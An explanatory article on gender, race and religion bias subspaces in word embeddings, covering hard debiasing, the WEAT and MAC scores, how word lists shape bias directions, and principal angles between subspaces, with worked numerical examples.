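# Bias subspaces in word embeddings: whether the gender, race and religion directions overlap, and what the angles between them mean

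## What is a bias subspace, and why would it matter if two of them overlap?

A word embedding gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near each other, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. Researchers have found directions in the space of vectors along which words differ by gender, race or religion. One or more such directions for a single category span a bias subspace. A standard way to reduce the bias is to subtract the part of each word vector that lies in that subspace.

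That treats one category at a time. In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text), Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) reported that the subspaces for gender, race and religion intersect. They suggested that this might be why removing one bias can spoil the removal of another. Their argument rests on vector arithmetic, a debiasing method from 2016 and a bias score from 2019.

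### Word vectors, cosine and projection

Real embeddings are large. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used one with 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each, which the GloVe method had produced from 840 billion words of web text. Three numbers per word are enough to show the arithmetic. Here is an invented embedding:

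- she = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- he = (−0.8, 0.6, 0)
- nurse = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48)

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For nurse and she it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0 = 0.864. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, and all three vectors here have length 1. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1 the cosine equals the dot product, so nurse has a cosine of 0.864 with she and −0.096 with he.

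Some closeness between "nurse" and "she" is expected, since nurses, women and men are all people. The problem is the gap between the cosine of "nurse" with "she" and its cosine with "he".

Subtracting he from she gives (1.6, 0, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives g = (1, 0, 0). This is a bias direction. A subspace is everything one can reach by adding up multiples of some chosen vectors, so one direction gives a line through the origin and two different directions give a plane. The orthogonal projection of a word vector $w$ onto a subspace $B$ is the point of $B$ nearest to $w$. If orthogonal vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ of length 1 span $B$, the projection is

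$$w_B = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (w \cdot b_j)\, b_j .$$

The dot product of nurse with g is 0.6, so the projection of nurse onto g is (0.6, 0, 0). Projection removal subtracts this projection from nurse, which leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), a vector orthogonal to g.

### One direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) popularized applying this idea to stereotypes in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied a word embedding trained on Google News articles with word2vec, a method from 2013. Differences between vectors in such an embedding often represent relationships. For example, man minus woman is close to king minus queen, and also to computer programmer minus homemaker.

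Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations in a news embedding onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" extreme, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" extreme. They then asked American crowd-workers how stereotypically female or male each occupation was. The ratings loosely matched the projections, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Projections from a GloVe embedding of web text matched those from the news embedding more closely, at 0.81, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one corpus or training method.

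A single word pair gives an unreliable estimate of the gender direction, because words have several uses (man is also an exclamation and a verb). "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" therefore used ten pairs, including she and he, daughter and son, and gal and guy, and looked for what their differences had in common. One direction accounted for most of the variation among these differences, and the paper took it as the gender direction. It left open that gender might need more than one dimension, and defined its method for a subspace of any size.

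### Hard debiasing

The method, hard debiasing, needs a bias subspace, a list of words that should be neutral, and sets of group words that should differ only by category, such as grandmother and grandfather. To get the neutral list, Bolukbasi and colleagues first picked out 218 words that are gendered by definition. They then trained a classifier to find more among the 3 million entries of the full embedding, which brought the total to 6,449 gendered words, and treated all other words as neutral.

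The algorithm then neutralizes each neutral word by subtracting its projection onto the bias subspace, which replaces $w$ with $w - w_B$, and rescales the result to unit length. In the invented embedding, nurse becomes (0, 0.64, 0.48) after the subtraction and (0, 0.8, 0.6) after the rescaling. Its cosine with both she and he is now 0.48.

It came out even because she and he, in this example, differ only along g. Real pairs seldom do. Suppose the table also has female = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and male = (0, 0, 1). The neutralized nurse has a cosine of 0.36 with female and 0.60 with male, so a preference survives (reversed, as it happens) although nurse no longer has any component along g. The remaining step, equalizing, therefore changes the group words. For a set $E$ of group words with mean $\mu$, let $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$ be the part of the mean outside the bias subspace. Each word in the set becomes

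$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert \nu \rVert^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert w_B-\mu_B\rVert}.$$

All words in the set now share the same component $\nu$ outside the subspace. Inside it, each word keeps only its direction from the set's mean, scaled so that the full vector has length 1. For female and male, the mean is (0.4, 0, 0.8), $\nu$ is (0, 0, 0.8), and the new vectors are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8).

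| Cosine of nurse with | she | he | female | male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.864 | −0.096 | 0.768 | 0.48 |
| After neutralizing and rescaling nurse | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| After equalizing both pairs | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Both pairs finish at the same value only by coincidence. Equalizing guarantees that babysit is as close to grandmother as to grandfather, and as close to gal as to guy, but babysit may still be closer to grandmother and grandfather than to gal and guy.

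The method depends on subtracting $\mu_B$ in the formula. In the news embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. Without centering, scaling would give the two words the same vector, and analogies such as "father is to male as mother is to female" would be lost. Even with centering, equalizing removes a useful distinction between "grandfather", which can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother", which cannot.

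Hard debiasing worked well when applied to gender alone. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, and 6% after debiasing. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the debiased one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

Race and religion have more than two groups, so the difference between two words cannot cover them. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) put three or more words in each set and otherwise kept the procedure, using an embedding trained on Reddit posts. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had found that words with similar biases still cluster together after projection removal, which means a word can have no component in the bias subspace and still have stereotyped neighbors. Manzini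 and colleagues repeated this warning and saw the same clustering in their own debiased vectors.

### Two scores: WEAT and MAC

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who modelled it on a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times. It takes two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. Each target word gets an association score, its average cosine with $A$ minus its average cosine with $B$:

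$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size compares the two target sets, in units of the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores of the words in $X$ and in $Y$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together.

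Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, work through a small example in which *he* scores 0.5, *man* 0.3, *woman* −0.6 and *she* −0.3. The group means are 0.4 and −0.45. Dividing their difference, 0.85, by the standard deviation, about 0.44, gives a $d$ of about 1.9, which is close to the maximum because $d$ ranges from −2 to 2. Caliskan and colleagues got a $d$ of 1.81 using eight male and eight female first names as targets and words for career and family as attributes. To get a p-value, they split the pooled targets into two halves in every possible way and counted how often the difference exceeded the observed one. The p-value was below 0.001.

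A large positive $d$ means that $X$ leans towards $A$ and $Y$ towards $B$, and a large negative one means the reverse. A value near 0 is harder to interpret. If $X$ holds one word that leans male and one that leans female, and $Y$ holds the same mixture, the averages cancel and $d$ is 0 even though every word is biased. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, concluded that a high effect size is a sure sign of bias but a low one means little. A later paper on the same kind of score, *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), proves that effect sizes have the same range whatever the attribute words, which makes them comparable between embeddings. It also proves that an effect size of 0 does not guarantee the absence of bias.

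WEAT contrasts two groups, so Manzini and colleagues devised another score for race and religion. MAC, the mean average cosine distance, takes one set $T$ of group words (church, synagogue, mosque) and a collection $\mathcal{A}$ of sets $A_j$ of stereotype words (violent, greedy), and averages the distances between them:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(T,\mathcal{A})=\frac{1}{|T|\,|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{A_j\in\mathcal{A}}\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(t,a)\bigr).$$

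Cosine distance runs from 0 to 2 and equals 1 at a right angle. The 2019 paper calls the score a cosine similarity, but the formula averages distances. Before debiasing, the Reddit embedding scored 0.623 for gender, 0.892 for race and 0.859 for religion. Hard debiasing, applied to one category at a time, raised these scores to 0.700, 0.925 and 0.934. Manzini and colleagues interpret a move towards 1 as less bias, while Cheng, Ge and Liu interpret a larger value as more bias removed, which is equivalent for scores below 1.

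MAC does not compare groups with one another. If the words for three religions each have a cosine of 0.3 with *violent*, MAC is 0.7, although no religion is closer to the word than the others. If one has a cosine of 0.3 and the other two have −0.15, MAC is exactly 1, although one religion is clearly closer. Schröder and colleagues argue against using MAC at all for reasons like these. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that MAC treats the distance from *greedy* to *jew*, which is a stereotype on the list, the same as the distance from *greedy* to *quran*, which is not. They also point out that the starting value of 0.859 for religion means an average cosine of only 0.141, and that many neutral words are closer to the religion words than that. The original study had no neutral words for comparison. The interference that Cheng, Ge and Liu set out to explain is a pattern in MAC scores.

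### What overlap would do

If we add a race direction r = (0, 1, 0) to the invented embedding, it is orthogonal to g, and neutralizing gender leaves nurse's component along r at 0.64. If instead r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the angle between r and g is about 53 degrees, and the same step reduces nurse's component along r from 0.872 to 0.512. So unless the two directions are orthogonal, subtracting gender can also change the race component that a second step would subtract.

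Overlap matters in language models as well as in the older tables of fixed word vectors. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language models, can remove a bias subspace, usually one-dimensional, from a model's internal vectors by projection. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias can raise or lower others. Religion was the most prone to this spillover, though the religion test set was small, which made its scores noisy. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared the sets of individual units associated with different biases and found that they overlap by 11.4% to 80.8%. Units are not subspaces, but their overlap raises the same practical concern that removing one bias may change another.

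### The three claims

Cheng, Ge and Liu started from social psychology, where "generalized prejudice" is the finding that people who devalue one group tend to devalue others. They tested whether biases in software are correlated in a similar way by reducing one bias and measuring the others. In classifiers that detect toxic comments, correcting for gender also lowered racial and religious bias. In word embeddings, correcting for gender first had the opposite effect. Hard debiasing for race alone raised the race MAC from 0.892 to 0.925, but debiasing for gender and then race left it at 0.892, no better than in the untreated embeddings.

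To explain this, they drew the three subspaces. Each was a plane spanned by the two leading directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They used PCA again to project the planes into three dimensions. They observed that the planes intersect at different angles, and that the angle between gender and race is smaller than the angle between gender and religion. Their interpretation of the drawing contains three separate claims.

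Saying that two bias subspaces overlap can mean that they share a whole line, or only that they meet at less than a right angle. In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) report something close to the stronger sense. They find that the individual subspaces intersect along roughly one common direction, which they use to debias for combined groups such as African American women. Either kind of overlap can be checked by measuring the geometry of the subspaces.

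The angle might also be taken to measure how related the biases are. Cheng, Ge and Liu infer from the smaller angle that gender and race "tend to be more correlated". This inference from vectors to stereotypes depends on the directions capturing the biases and little else. Two subspaces might be close for reasons unrelated to prejudice, for instance because the words that define them are similarly common or rare. Testing the claim requires a measure of relatedness that isn't derived from the angle.

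The last claim is that the overlap causes the interference. They say the intersection "might explain" why the neutralizing steps depend on one another. To explain the negative effects, they propose that the subspaces lie in opposite directions, so that successive removals cancel out. But there could be other causes, since each round of hard debiasing also equalizes group words, and that step could do the damage. If overlap is the cause, orthogonal subspaces should not interfere through neutralizing, and gender debiasing should disturb race more than it disturbs religion.

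## How are the gender, race and religion directions found, and how much of the bias do they hold?

Every bias subspace starts from a word list, so the angles that Cheng, Ge and Liu observed depend on the words chosen and on the method that turned them into directions. Other researchers have tested how much those choices matter and how much bias remains after the directions are removed.

### Three ways to compute a direction

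The simplest estimator is the scaled difference between one pair of words, such as *she* ($x$) and *he* ($y$):

$$g=\frac{x-y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}.$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues used *she* and *he* in their first experiments because both words are frequent and have few other senses. They also tested how well this pair and nine others sort words by gender. Crowd workers suggested words that are female or male by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*, and words that are female or male by stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. A word counted as female if its vector was closer to the female word of the pair. With *she* and *he*, this rule classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly. With *Mary* and *John* it classified 75% and 87% correctly, and with *female* and *male* 84% and 75%. Every pair captures gender, but some pairs do better on definitional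 words and others on stereotyped ones.

A second estimator averages each group first. For female words $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and male words $m_1,\dots,m_n$ with means $\bar s$ and $\bar m$, the direction is

$$v=\frac{\bar s-\bar m}{\lVert \bar s-\bar m\rVert}.$$

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, applied this formula to ten common female first names and ten male ones. The formula doesn't require word pairs, so it suits names such as *Victoria*, which has no male counterpart as *she* has *he*. They found racial directions the same way, by comparing twelve European-American first names with twelve African-American or twelve Hispanic ones. The words *latino* and *hispanic* were close to the Hispanic direction, which suggests that the direction captures more than a difference between names.

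The third estimator is PCA on defining sets $D_1,\dots,D_n$, such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. Subtracting each set's mean $\mu_i$ takes out what its words share, which here is being a grandparent. The remaining vectors go into a matrix

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{w\in D_i}(w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}.$$

PCA of these vectors gives perpendicular components, ordered by how much variation each explains. The first $K$ span the bias subspace. For a pair with difference $d_i$, subtracting the pair's mean leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, so $C$ is a quarter of the sum of the products $d_i d_i^{\top}$. Each pair is therefore weighted by the squared length of its difference vector.

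The estimators can disagree even on very little data. In the invented embedding, *she* minus *he* is (1.6, 0, 0) and *female* minus *male* is (0.8, 0, −0.4). Here are the gender directions that these two differences give:

| Estimator | Direction | Angle from *she* minus *he* |
|---|---|---|
| *she* minus *he* | (1, 0, 0) | 0° |
| *female* minus *male* | (0.894, 0, −0.447) | 26.6° |
| Difference between group means | (0.986, 0, −0.164) | 9.5° |
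| PCA on the centered pairs | (0.995, 0, −0.104) | 5.9° |
| PCA after scaling both differences to length 1 | (0.973, 0, −0.230) | 13.3° |

The PCA direction is closer to *she* minus *he* because that difference is longer. If both differences have length 1, they count equally and the direction falls halfway between them.

The estimators also differ in that PCA depends on which female word is paired with which male word, while the difference between group means does not. *Mother* minus *father* is mostly gender, but *mother* minus *guy* also contains parenthood, and PCA does not identify which of the two the researcher wanted.

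### Categories with three or more groups

For race and religion, Manzini and colleagues put one word per group in each defining set, subtracted the set's mean, and ran PCA on all the resulting vectors together:

$$\mathrm{PCA}\Bigl(\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\bigcup_{w\in D_i}(w-\mu_i)\Bigr).$$

This is almost the calculation above, except that it does not divide by the size of each set, so larger sets count for more. Their race lists covered Caucasians, African Americans and Asian Americans, and their religion lists covered Christians, Jews and Muslims. They compiled the lists largely from American studies of stereotypes and warned that the words might not suit other countries.

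A single direction is enough for one pair of words because their centered vectors are opposites. Three centered vectors sum to zero, so any two of them determine the third, and the three span at most a plane. In general, a set of $m$ words spans at most $m-1$ dimensions after centering.

A single direction can miss some of the differences between three religions. For example, three religions could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Removing the horizontal direction moves them to (0, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The second and third religions are as far apart as before, so a word that was closer to one of them than to the other still is. Removing both dimensions puts all three at the same point.

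The triangle also has equal variance in every direction within its plane, so PCA can identify the plane, but its first component is an arbitrary direction within it. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, but when the first two components have similar variance, a small change to the word list can rotate them a lot within nearly the same plane.

More dimensions make the result harder to interpret. A gender line has a female end and a male end, but with three groups on a line, as Manzini and colleagues acknowledge, you can't tell from the size of a word's component which group the word leans towards. They considered their subspaces robust because removing them changed MAC scores by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence that the subspaces contain something relevant to the score, but not that other word lists would have produced the same subspaces.

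### How many components to keep

Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing $K$ from the variance of each component or by setting a threshold. In practice the choice varies. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept one component for gender, and Cheng, Ge and Liu kept two for each category. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, kept one for nationality and two for religion. WEFE, a software library that implements Manzini and colleagues' method, keeps ten by default.

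If $K$ is too small, differences between groups remain, as in the triangle. If it is too large, the subspace includes directions mostly unrelated to the category. For example, four defining sets of three words span at most eight dimensions after centering. If PCA is set to return ten components, the last two have no variance and their directions are arbitrary, but projection removal still subtracts every neutral word's components along them.

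Manzini and colleagues tested the effect of $K$ for religion in an appendix. For each profession, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbors leaned towards a given religion, then correlated that count with the profession's own lean in the original embedding. A high correlation after debiasing means that professions still have neighbors with the same bias.

| Components removed | *jew* | *christian* | *muslim* |
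|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | 0.925 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.712 |

Removing one component slightly raised the correlation for *jew*. Removing a second lowered all three correlations, and removing a third made almost no difference, as expected if the three religions lie mainly in a plane. But even the lowest correlation is above 0.7, so most of this pattern lies outside the first three components.

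The number of components also affects any comparison between categories. Adding a component to a subspace can reduce but never increase its smallest principal angle with another subspace. Two planes may therefore look closer than two lines because they have more dimensions.

### How much the word list changes the direction

Two teams have measured the cosine between directions for the same category. Dev and Phillips used a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, and Dev and colleagues used one of web text. The angles here are computed from their cosines.

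| Directions compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from word pairs and from first names (Dev and Phillips) | 0.809 | 36° |
| Gender, from *he* and *she* and from first names (Dev and colleagues) | 0.80 | 37° |
| Gender, from *he* and *she* and from a list of gendered pairs (Dev and colleagues) | 0.76 | 41° |
| Nationality, from a partial and a full word list (Dev and colleagues) | 0.56 | 56° |
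| Religion, from a partial and a full word list (Dev and colleagues) | 0.72 | 44° |

All of these cosines are far from 1, but they are also far from chance, since two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine near 0. For nationality and religion, the partial lists were subsets of the full ones (eight of 40 nationality words and eight of 25 religion words), so the cosines are probably higher than they would be for two lists with no words in common.

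The religion figure may also understate the agreement because it compares only the leading directions, while Dev and colleagues removed a plane. Their first two religion components were fairly similar in size (the second was 0.71 of the first), so the two planes might agree better than the leading directions do. This explanation is weaker for nationality, where the second component was only 0.45 of the first. Gender's first component was less dominant than nationality's (its second was 0.57 of the first), so a dominant first component does not guarantee that another word list will reproduce it.

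In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on bias and tested them on embeddings they trained on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and book reviews. In one experiment, they kept the same gender words but shuffled the pairs. With the original pairs, the first component was much larger than the rest. After shuffling, no component dominated, and the words at the two ends of the first component no longer separated cleanly into female and male.

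For social class, with pairs such as *richest* and *poorest*, shuffling instead produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the intended pairs. Results for the Christianity and Islam lists, which have no obvious pairing, also depended on the order of the words. This is a problem for PCA on race and religion, because there is often no natural way to decide which words to group together.

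Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well a direction separates the lists that produced it. They ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine with the direction and took the difference between the two lists' average ranks, scaled to a maximum of 1. A pair of lists for women and men scored 0.909. A pair of lists of Black and White surnames scored 0.050, which is almost no separation. The surnames came from census data, and some, such as *harris* and *robinson*, were on both lists. The first names that Dev and Phillips used don't have this problem, so race directions built from names can differ greatly depending on which names are used.

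Even a high score does not show that a direction captures only the intended difference between groups. One pair of word lists for Asian and Caucasian people scored 0.910, but one list included *asia* and *china* and the other included *america*, so a direction built from them separates places as well as people. Antoniak and Mimno also cite work by Sedoc and Ungar, who found that names and pronouns can give different subspaces, and that a supposed gender subspace sometimes represents age.

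Two lists that are similar in meaning tend to give a weaker direction. Among randomly generated lists in the Wikipedia embedding, the similarity of two lists correlated at −0.67 with the variance that the first component explained. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments without the original code and confirmed most of the results. They found the same negative trend for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but almost none, or a slightly positive one, in the book reviews. Ordered pairs usually gave a dominant first component, though shuffled pairs sometimes gave a larger one. Researchers therefore have to check again how well a list works in each embedding.

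The choice of gender pair can reverse which way an individual word leans. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of the ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. On one projection score, *surgeon* leaned male when measured with *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*. Only about a quarter of professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Agreement between the pairs was 0.42 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Capitalizing a pair could change the results as much as replacing it. The pair *gal* and *guy* had an agreement of only 0.03 with *Gal* and *Guy*.

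That seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which each pair sorted at least 75% of words correctly. The earlier test was probably easier because crowd workers had suggested the most strongly gendered words they could think of. Many professions have only a small component along any gender direction, so tilting the direction modestly can change the component's sign.

### What this does to the angle between categories

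The angle between two categories cannot be known more precisely than the directions themselves. For example, a gender direction might be 70° from a race direction, but another reasonable word list could move the gender direction by 37°, the angle between the direction from *he* and *she* and the one from names. The angle to race could then be anywhere from 33° to 90°.

Most changes would be smaller than this worst case. If the gender direction moves by an angle $\alpha$ in a way that has nothing to do with race, the new cosine is approximately

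$$\cos\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\cos\alpha\,\cos\theta .$$

For $\theta$ = 70° and $\cos\alpha$ = 0.80, the cosine drops from 0.34 to 0.27 and the angle rises to 74°. Unrelated errors in the race direction would reduce the cosine further. Such noise makes two categories look closer to orthogonal than they are.

Errors that the two lists share can do the reverse. If eight of the twelve names on one racial list are male but only four of the twelve on the other are, the difference between the two lists' means includes a third of the average difference between male and female names. The race direction then overlaps with gender because of how the lists were chosen. Dev and Phillips avoided this by using eight male and four female names in each of their three racial lists. Word frequency could cause the same problem if one group's words are rarer in both categories.

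The claim that gender is closer to race than to religion means little unless the difference between the gender-race and gender-religion angles is larger than the change that other sensible word lists for the same categories would cause.

### How much bias lies in the subspace

Researchers often report how much variance the leading principal components explain. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, ran PCA on differences between gendered word pairs and removed the components from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. The first component held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%.

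These are shares of the variation among the defining pairs. They don't measure how much of the bias in words like *nurse* or *engineer* lies in the subspace. They also depend on the number of pairs. Suppose each of $n$ differences has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with a common gender direction, and that the differences have nothing else in common. The first component's share of the variance is then

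$$c^2+\frac{1-c^2}{n}.$$

With $c^2$ = 0.4, the first component explains 70% of the variance for two pairs, 46% for ten and 41% for fifty, although the pairs are equally gendered in every case. Ten pairs span at most ten dimensions, so ten components would always explain 100% of their variance. Kresin and colleagues report 93% for ten components, so they must have used more than ten pairs, and their 48% for the first component is not comparable with a figure from a shorter list.

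A comparison with random vectors is more informative. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged 1,000 draws of ten random vectors and found a gradual decline from one component to the next, without the large first component that gender pairs produce. Dev and Phillips looked at how the whole vocabulary varies within the space that ten gender pairs span. The first singular value, which measures spread along the leading direction, was almost twice the second. With random word pairs, there was no such drop. Both results support the existence of one main gender direction, but neither measures how much stereotyping lies along it.

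Kresin and colleagues addressed that question with two bias scores. One was direct bias, the average size of neutral words' components along a gender direction $g$:

$$\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|w\cdot g| .$$

Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings. Subtraction guarantees this result if $g$ is itself the first component. If $g$ were instead the direction between *he* and *she*, which has a cosine of 0.76 to the first component, about 65% of its length would remain after the removal. The near-zero score therefore shows that $g$ and the first component are nearly the same direction, but it is little evidence about bias in other directions.

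The other score, WEAT, uses words chosen separately from the defining pairs. As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, the WEAT score rose and fell irregularly, and the pattern varied between embeddings. Removing any single component had little effect. They concluded that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. Removing more components also did more damage to the embeddings, since words kept fewer of their original nearest neighbors.

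They say they assume the pair differences average to zero, but differences that share a gender direction cannot average to zero. Their formula never subtracts the average, so it keeps the shared direction. The stated assumption could mislead anyone who repeats the method with a standard PCA program, which would subtract the average and lose most of the gender difference.

The gender component of a typical word is small. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a direct bias of 0.08 across 327 occupations. If two occupations each have a gender component of 0.08, removing it changes their dot product by only 0.0064, which leaves most clusters of stereotyped words intact.

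In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured that clustering. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words from the Google News embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm, which groups vectors by closeness without using labels, split the words by gender with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% afterwards, compared with 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88% after debiasing.

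They repeated both tests on GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to put gender information into one coordinate that users can then drop. Clustering accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe, and classifier accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65%. So the problem is not specific to hard debiasing. They think the gender direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it.

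These accuracies don't measure the percentage of bias that remains. The male-leaning words included *rookie* and *training_camp*, which would be close to each other even without gender stereotypes because both are about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*. They proposed a measure of how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, and attributed to gender 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, but only 2% of that between *footballer* and *football*. Gonen and Goldberg's tests don't separate similarity that comes from gender from similarity that comes from a shared topic. For some uses that hardly matters, since a hiring program that learned to prefer sporting words could disadvantage women whatever made those words cluster.

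Dev and colleagues argue that projecting every word, including gendered ones, avoids the leftover bias that Gonen and Goldberg found. That seems unlikely to help with the clustering test, because hard debiasing had already neutralized all the words in it. Projecting the whole vocabulary along the same direction gives those words the same vectors, apart from their lengths.

Dev and colleagues have stronger evidence from natural language inference, a task that uses embeddings. A model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a cabinet", so the correct label is neutral. Dev and colleagues generated about two million such pairs from occupations and gendered words. With the original GloVe vectors, the model labelled 39.4% of them neutral. That rose to 51.9% after they removed the *he*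 and *she* direction and retrained the model. Removing random directions made little difference, so the gender direction matters, but removing it eliminated only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

Similar tests paired nationalities and religions with words such as *evil* and *smart*. Removing one nationality direction raised the share of neutral answers from 76.0% to 88.7%, and removing two religion directions raised it from 76.5% to 89.4%. Each removal cut the wrong answers by more than half. The word sets differ too much from those in the gender tests for a strict comparison, and some wrong answers are ordinary model errors.

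Dev and Phillips found an even larger effect for race. They used half of their first names to find the direction and the other half to test it. Removing the direction lowered the WEAT effect size for African-American and European-American names from 1.803 to 0.425. Removing a gender direction lowered a WEAT score for career and family words from 1.623 to only about 1.2. A direction can therefore hold most of the association in one test and a small part in another. It also doesn't have to be reproducible to be effective. The nationality direction had the lowest agreement between word lists, but removing it eliminated about as many wrong answers as removing the religion plane.

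## How is the angle between two subspaces measured, and what would chance give?

The cosine gives the angle between two directions, but Cheng, Ge and Liu compared planes, and two planes contain infinitely many pairs of directions at many different angles. Mathematicians describe the relative position of two subspaces with a short list of principal angles, a concept that *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Knyazev, 2012) traces to Camille Jordan in 1875.

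### Principal angles

The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each further principal angle is the angle between the closest pair orthogonal to the vectors already chosen. There are as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions, so two lines have one and two planes have two.

A short calculation replaces the search. Choose an orthonormal basis for each subspace, which is a set of orthogonal unit vectors that span it, and make these vectors the columns of two matrices $A$ and $B$. The entries of $A^\top B$ are the dot products between the two bases, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles:

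$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i(A^\top B).$$

*Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) gives the reason. Every unit vector in the first subspace can be written as $Au$, and every unit vector in the second as $Bv$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. The cosine of the angle between them is $u^\top A^\top B v$, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of $A^\top B$.

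For an example in four dimensions, let $e_1,\dots,e_4$ be unit vectors along the axes. One plane is the span of $e_1$ and $e_2$. The other is the span of $b_1=0.5e_1+0.866e_3$ and $b_2=e_4$. Only $e_1$ and $b_1$ have a non-zero dot product, so

$$A^\top B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 0.5 and 0, and the principal angles are 60° and 90°.

The singular values do not depend on the basis chosen for each plane. For example, $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(b_1-b_2)/\sqrt2$ span the same plane as $b_1$ and $b_2$. Each has a cosine of 0.354 with $e_1$, which on its own would suggest an angle of 69°, but the singular values are still 0.5 and 0. This independence is useful for religion and race, whose leading PCA components can rotate within nearly the same plane. That would change the angle between the first components for gender and race, but not the principal angles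 between the planes.

### A shared line, a small angle and a right angle

A cosine of exactly 1 means the subspaces share a line, and the number of cosines equal to 1 is the dimension of their intersection. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8°, and two lines at that angle still meet only at the origin. If all the cosines are 0, the subspaces are orthogonal.

| Plane compared with span($e_1$, $e_2$) | Cosines | Principal angles | Shared line? |
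|---|---|---|---|
| span($e_1$, $e_3$) | 1, 0 | 0°, 90° | Yes, along $e_1$ |
| span($0.5e_1+0.866e_3$, $e_4$) | 0.5, 0 | 60°, 90° | No |
| span($0.707e_1+0.707e_3$, $0.707e_2+0.707e_4$) | 0.707, 0.707 | 45°, 45° | No |
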